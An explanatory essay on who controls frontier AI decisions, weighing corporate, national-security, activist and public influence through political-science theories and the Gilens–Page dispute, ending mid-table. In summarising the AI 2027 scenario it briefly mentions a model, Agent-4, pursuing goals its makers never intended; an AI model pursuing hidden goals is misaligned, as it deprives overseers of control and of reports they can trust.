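# Who decides on frontier AI: the evidence on elites, activist minorities and public opinion

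## Who could decide, and what there is to decide

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Most of the companies that do this work are American, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. People disagree about who decides how fast such models arrive, who may use them and under what rules. The candidates are the companies' boards and founders, national security officials, organised minorities of activists or lobbyists, and the wider public.

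Who decides matters to anyone who wants to change the course of AI, because they need to know whom to persuade. If a few chief executives decide, a petition with a million signatures has an effect only if it worries one of them, and taking a job inside the company may achieve more, whereas that job would be wasted effort if voters decide. Different people probably decide different things, so it helps to start with what the decisions are.

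### Five decisions

| Decision | Who formally holds it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Paying for computing power | Boards and executives of AI developers and of the cloud companies that build data centres, together with the investors and lenders who supply the money |
| Starting a training run: the computation, often costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, that produces a new model | The developer's executives; no federal law obliges them to get a licence first |
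| Releasing a model: letting people outside the developer use it, and choosing which people | The developer's chief executive, subject to whatever powers its board has; federal officials also reviewed some models in 2026 |
| Making rules | Congress and the president, federal agencies acting under existing laws, and state legislatures and governors; courts can strike the results down |
| Permitting data centres | Mostly counties, cities and the state regulators of land, water and electricity |

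Companies make the first three decisions and governments make the last two. Ordinary people have a formal role only in the last two, through the officials they elect or, in some places, a referendum. People arguing about who controls AI often confuse these decisions. A county that refuses a data centre keeps some computing power out of the county, but the developer can still train its next model elsewhere. A state can require developers to publish safety plans without deciding whether anyone may train a model. Public opposition that blocks a data centre is therefore weak evidence that the public can influence training runs.

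Releasing a model is the decision that most resembles one person pressing a button. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares it to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She describes the heads of frontier companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as "single individuals making consequential decisions" about models that could eventually harm millions. The main limit of the comparison, which she notes, is that a missile does its damage directly, while a released model does it later, when people use it maliciously at scale. The comparison also misses models that a company uses heavily in-house but never releases, which rules that take effect at release would not cover.

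### Four accounts of who decides

The simplest account of who decides on frontier AI is that the companies do, because they hold the formal power, while everyone else can only comment. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes current development in this way, as mostly private and subject to minimal oversight. People who accept some version of this description can still disagree completely about what to do. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control, and that the country should refuse them this time. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it taken out of the hands of "oligarchs".

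Elites are the few people whose office, wealth or expertise gives them direct access to a decision. They include founders and directors, cabinet officials, and the scientists whom officials consult. These groups may want opposite things, so "elites decide" is an incomplete answer.

In the second account, national security control, officials decide. Its best-known statement is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 there will be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). In his scenario, capabilities jump a few more times, and scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens Washington, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or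 proof that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. The labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions, and the core researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues for the project. He thinks superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, would be a decisive weapon, and that nobody will leave such a weapon with "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards)". He thinks a startup cannot protect its models from Chinese intelligence agencies. He also doubts that regulation would work, because the hard choices would come weekly and rest on ambiguous data, more like decisions in a war than in rulemaking. He uses Covid as an example of how fast the change could come, since the country went from dismissing the threat to shutting down within weeks.

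Aschenbrenner bases his forecast mainly on two cases, Covid and the atomic bomb, in which the state eventually acted. The evidence would support him less if it also included threats that governments noticed and left alone. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes what he is forecasting as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, but Aschenbrenner himself expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This ambiguity makes the forecast harder to check, because extensive defence contracts could count as "The Project" while company boards still chose what to train.

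Others have recommended what he predicts. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The news site MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, though the commission only advises Congress. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, is based on twelve months' work on how to set up and secure such a programme. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race already under way "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. But private companies were running that race, so the slogan shows how an official saw the work and is little evidence of who was directing it.

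In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned the same expectation into a month-by-month story, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, with their median guesses somewhat later. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in house and takes care to brief the executive branch, since by then hardly anyone else could stop it. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that the newest model, Agent-4, is pursuing goals its makers never intended. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but backs off when employees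 protest.

The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and its members' fears. In the other, it votes 6–4 to carry on. In that ending, China offers a pause and the American public mostly favours talks, but the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?"

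Both endings begin with the same leak and outrage, and the committee votes in them differ by two members. In this story, the public can cause the committee to be created and can frighten its members, but cannot compel their decision. The scenario's published summary predicts that most people will not know what the best systems can do, and that a small group of company leaders and officials will make the pivotal decisions with little oversight. A scenario is not evidence that things will go this way. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* also do not count as two independent opinions, since former OpenAI employees led the writing of both.

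The same group, the AI Futures Project, later published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a "hypothetical wise statesman president" who proposes a joint regime to China. The outcome these writers hope for therefore depends on the same few offices as the one they fear.

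On the third account, activist minorities decide. An activist minority is a small organised group, for or against a technology, that works on a policy far harder than most people do. The definition covers both protesters outside a laboratory and lobbyists in a Senate office. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies partly on this account when it argues that Aschenbrenner's essay is worth worrying about because people like him have helped to turn earlier issues into matters of national security. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, also fits the definition. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read its *AI 2027*. That doesn't show he acted on it, but few pressure groups get a vice president to read their work. A group can consistently forecast that officials will decide and then lobby officials, so the second and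 third accounts can both look true of the same event.

In the last account, majority opinion determines AI policy through elections. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, starts from the premise that public attitudes will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. The first claim is about democratic right, while the second is a prediction about politicians that surveys of attitudes cannot test by themselves.

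Much of that prediction depends on salience, which is how much attention the public pays to an issue and how much the issue affects their votes. The scenario in *AI 2027* illustrates the difference between salience and opinion. In July 2027, opinion is against OpenBrain, with 60% of the public disapproving and 25% approving, but this leads only to some economic help from the White House in August. The subpoenas and the Oversight Committee come in October, when salience has reached the point that 20% call AI the country's most important problem.

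### When policy matches the polls

A group has influence when it causes a change in policy that would not have happened without it. Comparing laws with polls does not show this. It measures congruence, which is how closely policy matches what a group wants, whether or not the group caused it.

A policy can match public opinion without being caused by it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals realise that same July that they are losing and press for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail, but if they had succeeded, the new law would have matched the polls. It would still have been the work of a handful of companies trying to hold back a competitor, and it would have passed just as easily if the public had never heard of OpenBrain.

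The mistake also runs the other way. The White House in the scenario presses on with a technology that voters dislike, but pays for job training and unemployment insurance to placate them. That is influence without congruence. A real case of plain mismatch is nuclear launch authority. As Gibbons notes, polling finds most Americans uncomfortable with leaving the decision to the president alone, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. The policy stands. (Low salience is a plausible reason, as presumably few people vote on launch procedures.)

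So the informative cases are those in which the groups want different things. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used such disagreements in their well-known test of rival theories, and the four accounts of AI also lead to different predictions in these cases.

If companies decide, we should expect training runs and releases to depend on money, competition and founders' convictions. We should expect them to continue even when polls show public opposition, and to stop when a company's own leaders become alarmed or the capital runs out. Laws should tend to take the form that companies asked for.

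If national security officials control frontier AI, they should be able to delay or redirect a release that a company wants, often before the public has heard of the model. Major shifts in policy should follow intelligence about China or an alarming demonstration, and elections should change little unless they replace the officials who make these decisions.

If activist minorities decide, we would expect two states with nearly identical polls to end up with different laws because only one had an organised campaign, and policy to change while public opinion stays flat. If majorities decide, we would expect policy to change after opinion does, most of all on salient questions and near elections. We would also expect policy to sometimes go against what the companies all want, and politicians who defy the majority to lose seats.

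Each account could be right about a different row of the table. Even if companies decide on training runs, voters could still decide on data centres.

### Power that leaves no record

All of these tests assume an open dispute, with a proposal, two sides and an outcome. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that power also lies in keeping a matter off the agenda, so that no dispute ever opens. Secrecy is the obvious way to do this, but the wording of a commitment can also do it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. It defines deployment as release to outsiders and uses its strongest models only internally, so it never has to share them. Nobody refuses a request or holds a vote, so a researcher who counted recorded conflicts would find none and might conclude that everyone was content.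 Detecting this kind of power requires asking who knew about a model and when, and which proposals never got a hearing.

In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes added a further form of power, shaping what people want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a case of this kind about American officials. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". If companies led officials to want a race, a record of officials freely choosing to race understates the companies' influence.

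This is hard to prove. The advertisement is evidence of an attempt but not of its effect, and the commission that advises Congress on China had called for a race two months earlier. Years of earlier lobbying may have persuaded the commissioners, or they may have reached that position on their own, given what they already believed about China. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies a related idea, securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a security threat is itself a political act because it removes the matter from ordinary debate and licenses exceptional measures. On that view, the decision that matters may come well before any committee meets, when officials accept that AI is a race and that losing it is the danger. An official would sign the eventual order, but we could not tell from the signature whether officials or companies had been in control.

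## Why small groups can prevail over majorities

Majorities in democracies often fail to get what they want, even though they can in principle vote for it. Sometimes they get it suddenly, after years in which nobody seemed to care. Economists and political scientists have spent decades explaining both patterns.

### Five firms against 100 million people

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each and give 100 million people $20 each. It would cost $1 billion in total and bring $2 billion in benefits, so the people who gain could repay the firms in full and keep half their gains. The rule may still fail, because only the firms have much reason to fight over it.

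If a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and cuts the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it is worth $20 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing. If one of the 100 million people spends a day writing to legislators and raises the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, which is probably generous, her expected gain is a five-hundredth of a cent. If everyone gave a dollar, they would have $100 million, ten times the firms' budget, but each person does better by keeping the dollar because she gets her $20 if the rule passes whether or not she gave.

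The economist Mancur Olson generalized this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not work for a shared goal, even if they all agree on it, unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, as each firm does here. If the campaign cost $50 million, no single firm would pay for it, but the five would together gain $100 million and could agree to pay $10 million each. They would then be an "intermediate" group, small enough for members to notice who isn't paying. The 100 million are a "latent" group, which is too large for that.

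Latent groups sometimes organise, but Olson thought they needed "selective incentives" to do so, meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributes. Many American states, for example, would fund a county's agricultural adviser only if local farmers formed an association. Those associations grew into the Farm Bureau, whose insurance companies normally sold only to members. Olson argued that the Farm Bureau's lobbying power was a by-product of the advice and the insurance.

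Business does not always win, however. Olson argued that single industries are powerful because they are small groups. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a latent group like any other. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers paid about half of its costs, and business still failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. The developers of frontier AI are few enough to be a privileged or intermediate group, but only on rules that hurt all of them. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's rivals want a rule that would not hurt every developer.

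Critics of Olson's theory point to the mass movements that formed anyway. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Shifting Involvements* (1982), observed that the protests of the late 1960s began just after Olson had explained why large groups do not act. Hirschman explained the protests by arguing that many people count the effort of taking part as a benefit rather than a burden. Olson had already admitted that his theory gave little insight into religious and philanthropic lobbies. He also refused to defend it by counting the satisfaction of doing good as a private reward, because then no evidence could refute the theory.

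He wrote in a footnote that if people expect a nearly infinite benefit from a utopia, even a minuscule increase in its probability can make an individual's effort worthwhile. Much the same reasoning applies to someone who believes that AI could kill everyone.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) takes up a different answer to Olson, from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver. A large group is more likely to contain the critical mass of instigators needed to start collective action, and it can succeed without most of its members. If one in 100,000 of the people who stand to gain $20 cares enough to work unpaid, the rule has 1,000 activists behind it. The contest is then between two minorities, and nearly all of the majority takes no part.

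### Widening the fight

Those 1,000 activists would probably lose to the firms in a committee room, so they have reason to move the fight elsewhere. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that who wins a conflict depends heavily on how many people are in it. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry joins in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. The winning side therefore tries to keep the conflict private, while the losing side appeals to public authority.

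In Olson's theory, a large number of lobbyists in the capital suggests strength, but Schattschneider took pressure politics as a sign that somebody had already lost in private. Counting lobbyists can't settle whether they reflect strength or an earlier defeat. Schattschneider also thought that the greatest danger to any cause is a bigger, unrelated conflict that takes the public's attention, so a majority that worries about AI may get nothing because it worries more about rent.

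Schattschneider offered all this as a way of looking at politics, and said that nobody can prove a point of view. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper turned part of it into something easier to test. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The rules differed, but in all four countries the managers of large firms got the ones they favoured, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper attributes this to quiet politics, decisions made while salience is low. Managers then do well because they have a strong lobby and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. (Expert networks, specialists who share a diagnosis and a remedy and bring both to officials, presumably benefit from the same quiet.)

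The review *Quiet politics* (2011) describes one of Culpepper's cases, the Peters Committee, which met in the Netherlands in 1997 to write a voluntary code for companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and unions had no seat. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations, so scholars of corporate finance call it a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper thinks it succeeded, because the managers on it most wanted to keep their defences against takeovers, and they did. When judging a voluntary promise, it therefore helps to know which binding rule its drafters hoped to avoid.

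When an issue becomes highly salient, the managers lose this advantage, because journalists have reason to learn the technical details and politicians have reason to take up the issue. Data centres are the obvious candidate in AI, because local opposition has made some of them highly salient.

However, a group that loses its advantage can still win. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Swiss business was united in three popular votes. It lost those on immigration and executive pay, but won the one on inheritance tax after persuading voters that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. He also thinks that very large individual companies, including technology companies, are replacing business associations as the main lobbyists, which lets governments play firms off against each other. After the financial crisis, Britain's large banks each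 fought for their own interests when they saw that harsh reforms were coming.

A scandal can bring a quiet issue to public attention. According to the California Review of Books' review of their recent book *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee think a scandal needs three things to bring reform: emotion (usually anger), information that clearly shows someone is being harmed, and latent public opinion that already leans towards reform. Their cases include Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which led to billions in fines, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. If they are right, public opinion can have no visible effect for years and still determine what happens after a scandal. A study that compared each year's polls with the same year's laws would miss this delayed effect.

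### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy in a field can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most to small groups, typically an agency, a congressional committee and the industry concerned. A group keeps control as long as outsiders view the subject favourably, for example as a source of progress or cheap energy. When that view turns negative, other committees, courts and state governments claim a part in the decisions, and opponents who lost in one place try another. Each new body that gets involved draws more attention to the issue, which leads others to get involved.

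In later work on American federal budgets, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found that far more of the yearly changes in spending were tiny, more were enormous, and fewer were moderate than in a bell curve. Limited attention would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whose attention shifted, because a frightened cabinet can change policy as abruptly as a frightened electorate can.

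For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Occasionally a crisis or an election brings them together and opens a "policy window", and people who have kept a proposal ready attach it to a current problem. Windows close quickly, so there is seldom time to devise a new policy after a window opens.

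Kingdon also found that different people control different parts of the process. Presidents, legislators, journalists and (through elections) voters affect which problems get attention, while specialists such as academics, congressional staff and lobbyists mostly write the options. Public alarm could therefore produce a law on dangerous AI that takes its definition of "dangerous" from a draft a think tank wrote three years earlier. The public and an elite would each have caused a different part of that law. Aschenbrenner's forecast also relies on a window, but the fright he expects could equally help people who have already drafted a treaty or a licensing bill.

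### When voters follow leaders

All of these theories treat what the public wants as given. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have no fixed view on most policies. They hear arguments, largely from politicians and experts, and reject those they can tell conflict with their own values. When polled, they answer based on whatever comes to mind first.

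If this is right, the people who follow politics most closely should agree with leaders more than anyone else does when leaders agree with each other, because they hear the most. They should also split the furthest when leaders split along party lines. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Early on, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported the war. After prominent liberals turned against it, attentive liberals did too.

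In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their opinions or their choice of politician came first. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As the proposal got more coverage, voters' views on it lined up more closely with their choice of candidate. Lenz found that many of them had chosen the candidate first, learned his position and then adopted it, rather than choosing him for his policy. Voters in his studies did judge politicians on performance, above all on the economy. This gives voters real power, but it works better for punishing politicians after a disaster than for choosing a policy that would prevent one.

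AI could make it much cheaper for leaders to influence public opinion. Nadav Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) models mathematically how they would respond. The model has two possible policies, and chance determines which one the ruling elite wants in each period. The elite needs the support of at least half the public to enact that policy. It can spend resources to win support, but the cost rises ever more steeply with the share of people whose opinion it has to change.

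Let H be the value to the elite of getting its way once, and c(x) the cost of moving a share x of the public. In the last period, when the elite has no future to plan for, it will move opinion by at most Δ, where c(Δ) = H. For example, if H = 1 and c(x) = 25x², then Δ = 0.2, so the elite can overturn an opposing majority of up to 70%. If better technology cuts the cost to 4x², Δ rises to 0.5 and the elite can overturn a unanimous public.

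In earlier periods, the elite also has to consider that it may want the opposite policy later. An even split is therefore more useful to it than a 70% majority, because a small push can then produce a majority for either policy. Kunievsky proves that if a single elite moves opinion at all, it moves it towards 50–50, and gets there faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, the rival can tip an even split as easily as the elite in office can. The elite in office may therefore prefer a majority slightly too big for the rival to overturn, with support at ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. In the long-run simulations, this defence fails once persuasion is easy enough, and opinion moves to an even split.

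The model contains no data. Its public never organises or grows suspicious of the messages, and an elite that is out of office cannot persuade anyone. "Polarisation" means only that opinion is evenly divided, not that the two sides dislike each other. The model also applies only to decisions that need majority support, which in AI would mean some laws but not training runs. Still, it is a good warning about congruence between policy and opinion, because the elite may have manufactured the majority opinion that policy follows under Kunievsky's assumption of majority rule.

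### A riot that depends on one person

The average of people's opinions may not predict what they will do, even when those opinions are their own. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices that depend on how many others have already made them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does.

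Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one person, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

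More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds now measured as shares of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

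The same arithmetic could apply to engineers deciding whether to sign an open letter, or to senators who will break with their party only if others do. Staff at two AI companies could be equally worried, yet resign en masse at one and stay silent at the other.

People in Granovetter's model always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko tested how much that matters by letting people occasionally join too early or hold back, with an average error rate of about 3%. At the critical spread of 12.2, only a quarter of Granovetter's cascades reached nearly everyone, but when people made errors, the cascades reached the whole group within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. If this carries over to politics, luck should matter more on a company board than in a national movement. These results come from simulations, though experimenters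 have also looked for tipping points in groups of real people. The threshold model is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since any failed protest can be explained by supposing that someone with the right threshold was missing.

### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories can be true at once, and with hindsight most of them can explain almost any law. To tell which ones apply, we need evidence from before the outcome, or comparisons in which only one thing changes.

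A long AI bill can help test these explanations, because the same firms lobby on clauses that get very different amounts of attention. If small numbers are enough to win, the firms should do about equally well on all clauses that would cost them similar amounts. If Culpepper is right, they should win on the obscure clauses and lose ground on the well-known ones. Who goes public first is also evidence. On Schattschneider's account, a company that is winning avoids publicity, so a sudden advertising campaign suggests that it has lost, or fears losing, somewhere less visible.

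Researchers can test Kingdon's claim that voters raise the alarm and specialists supply the remedy by comparing laws with older drafts. If he is right, much of a law's wording should be older than the crisis that got it passed. If legislators instead wrote the law from scratch in response to their constituents, most of the wording should be new. If AI policy moved in steady, moderate steps while attention rose and fell, that would be evidence against Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

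The best way to test Zaller's and Lenz's explanations is to interview the same people repeatedly. Voters who change their minds about AI only after their party's leaders do are probably following them, but that explanation fails if voters shift while the leaders are silent or still disagree with the new view. Testing for threshold effects requires confidential surveys, conducted before any protest, that ask people what they think and how many others would have to act before they would. A sudden wave of protest with no earlier change in private opinion would point to a cascade.

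Kunievsky's single-elite model predicts that an elite will sometimes spend resources to shrink its own majority. This is a strange prediction, since most politicians with a comfortable majority try to keep it. If an elite did this, it would be hard to think of a reason other than the one in the model.

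## Statistical studies of whose preferences predict policy

Researchers can test such theories on many decisions at once by collecting hundreds of proposed policies, finding out who wanted each one, and seeing which ones the government adopted. The best-known study of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on American policy, while average citizens have little or none. Several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a stronger claim than Gilens and Page made. Political scientists have argued about the result since, mostly by reanalysing the same data.

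### 1,779 proposals

Gilens's team collected questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, such as giving the president a line-item veto or building a fence along the whole Mexican border. Gilens and Page analysed 1,779 of these proposed changes, of which 588 (about a third) were made within four years of the survey.

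Gilens estimated support at each income level by fitting a curve to the answers of richer and poorer respondents. The 2014 study uses people at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens and people at the 90th to represent economic elites. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. "Affluent" is a better term for this group than "elite", since few of its members have direct access to a cabinet secretary.

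Gilens's team also coded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and Gilens and Page combined these into one score for each proposal:

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same sum for groups opposed. Because of the logarithm, each additional group on a side counts for less than the one before. With no groups opposed, the first group strongly in favour raises the score by 0.69 and the second by 0.41.

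Gilens and Page then used regressions to estimate how much a proposal's chance of success rises with each group's support. They first ran a separate regression for each group, then one that included all three, so that they could estimate this for each group while holding the other two groups' support fixed.

| | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
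| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seem to matter when they are the only group in the model, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the affluent and interest groups are added. In the combined model, a proposal's chance of success rises from about 18% when 20% of the affluent support it to about 45% when 80% do. The chance rises from 16% to 47% as interest groups go from strong opposition to strong support, but stays at around 30% whether few or most average citizens are in favour.

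The combined model explains only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. This does not make the coefficients wrong, but "domination" is a strange word for the result when most of what determines whether a proposal succeeds lies outside the model's three measures.

### When the affluent and the middle disagree

The main difficulty is that affluent and middle-income Americans want nearly the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean that one group's support perfectly predicts the other's. When both groups want the same policy, we can't tell which of them policymakers are responding to. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the minority of cases in which the groups differ.

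The estimates also depend on a correction for survey error. An ordinary regression on these data gave implausible coefficients, which Gilens and Page attributed to errors that push both groups' answers in the same direction, as a leading question might. They compared 116 sets of similar questions from the same years, estimated that such errors accounted for 17% of the groups' shared variation, and removed that portion. This reduced the correlation between the groups' preferences to 0.78.

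In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took a simpler approach, keeping only the 185 proposals on which most affluent people and most middle-income people took opposite sides. The two majorities agreed on the other 1,594.

| Who wanted the change | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent, against the middle | 40 | 67 |
| The middle, against the affluent | 20 | 58 |

The affluent won 98 of these disputes (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%). Branham and colleagues call this nearly a coin flip.

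But the middle had an advantage, because most of the disputes ended with no change and the middle more often wanted no change. If the government had ignored both groups and given every proposal the same 60-in-185 chance, the affluent would have won about 87 disputes and the middle about 98, which is the reverse of what happened. Comparing success rates is more informative. Changes that only the affluent wanted succeeded 37% of the time, and changes that only the middle wanted succeeded 26% of the time. Branham and colleagues report this difference as barely statistically significant, but a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The true gap could plausibly be zero or as large as 25 percentage points.

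The results are less reassuring when the poor are included. When majorities of both the poor and the middle wanted a change that the affluent opposed, it succeeded in 11 of 54 cases (20%), slightly less often than changes that no group's majority wanted (24%). Changes that only the affluent wanted succeeded 38% of the time, almost as often as changes that all three groups wanted (40%). These are the starkest of several possible comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated the differences.

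Some of the proposals also refer to the same event. The political scientist Omar Bashir noticed that at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement each count as a victory for the affluent, although Congress approved the agreement only once.

### The dispute over the regression

Bashir's main objection, in 2015, was that a regression with two such similar groups could easily estimate average citizens' influence at zero by chance. He simulated datasets in which average citizens had real influence, with a coefficient of 0.41 instead of 0.03, and in more than a fifth of them the regression estimated that influence at close to zero.

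Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir's simulation was faulty. A high correlation between two groups makes the estimates less precise but does not push them towards zero, and the published standard error of 0.08 already allows for the imprecision. Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the 5% that resembled the real one in certain ways, which happened to be those where average citizens appeared to have little influence. When Gilens removed that filter, along with a step that turned the simulated outcomes into yes or no, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave an estimate near zero.

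Gilens seems to be right about the simulation, but Bashir also pointed to the 185 disputes, and that argument doesn't depend on a simulation. Gilens and Page wrote that citizens "generally lose" when a majority of them disagrees with economic elites. In their own data, counting the affluent as the elites, middle-income citizens lost 53% of these disputes.

Gilens also has an answer to this in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), as Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) notes. Status quo bias makes a simple majority a poor cut-off, since barely having a majority is different from having a large one. In the book, the groups do about equally well when their preferences are close, and the affluent do better than the others as the gap widens. Gilens and Page also wrote a general reply, which the political science site Good Authority dates to May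 2016, saying that none of the critiques undermined their central claims. But the win rates are much easier to reconcile with the weaker claim that the affluent have an advantage that grows with the disagreement than with the claim that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

In 2015 Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Politicians who listen only to the affluent can still give the middle class what it most wants, if both groups rank policies in the same order. Enns calls this "coincidental representation". Suppose 60% of the affluent and 72% of the middle class want more money for schools, while 40% of the affluent and 52% of the middle class want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but both prefer the school funding, so a politician who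 listened only to the affluent would start with it. Enns found that the correlation between the two groups' support was still 0.68 on proposals where they differed by more than ten points. On his account, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class, which is why the middle class does not revolt.

In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) answered that he had always distinguished a group's influence on policy from congruence, the match between policy and the group's preferences. He also argued that the preferences of middle-income and affluent people coincided only partly, since the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) replied that this comparison used 5.1% of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate in those cases would have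 changed about 20 policy outcomes in over two decades.

Both can be right. Enns's argument explains why middle-income Americans might be fairly content with the policies they got, but they would still have no protection on an issue where the affluent start to want something else.

### Simpson's paradox

Enns's 2026 article is a more serious challenge because it concerns the method Gilens used to get around the correlation. In his book, Gilens looked only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. On the 723 proposals where the affluent and the poor differed by that much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

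An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are four equally large batches of proposals:

| Batch | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the affluent | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| More popular with the affluent | 50% | 70% | 37% |
| More popular with the poor | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| More popular with the poor | 70% | 50% | 33% |

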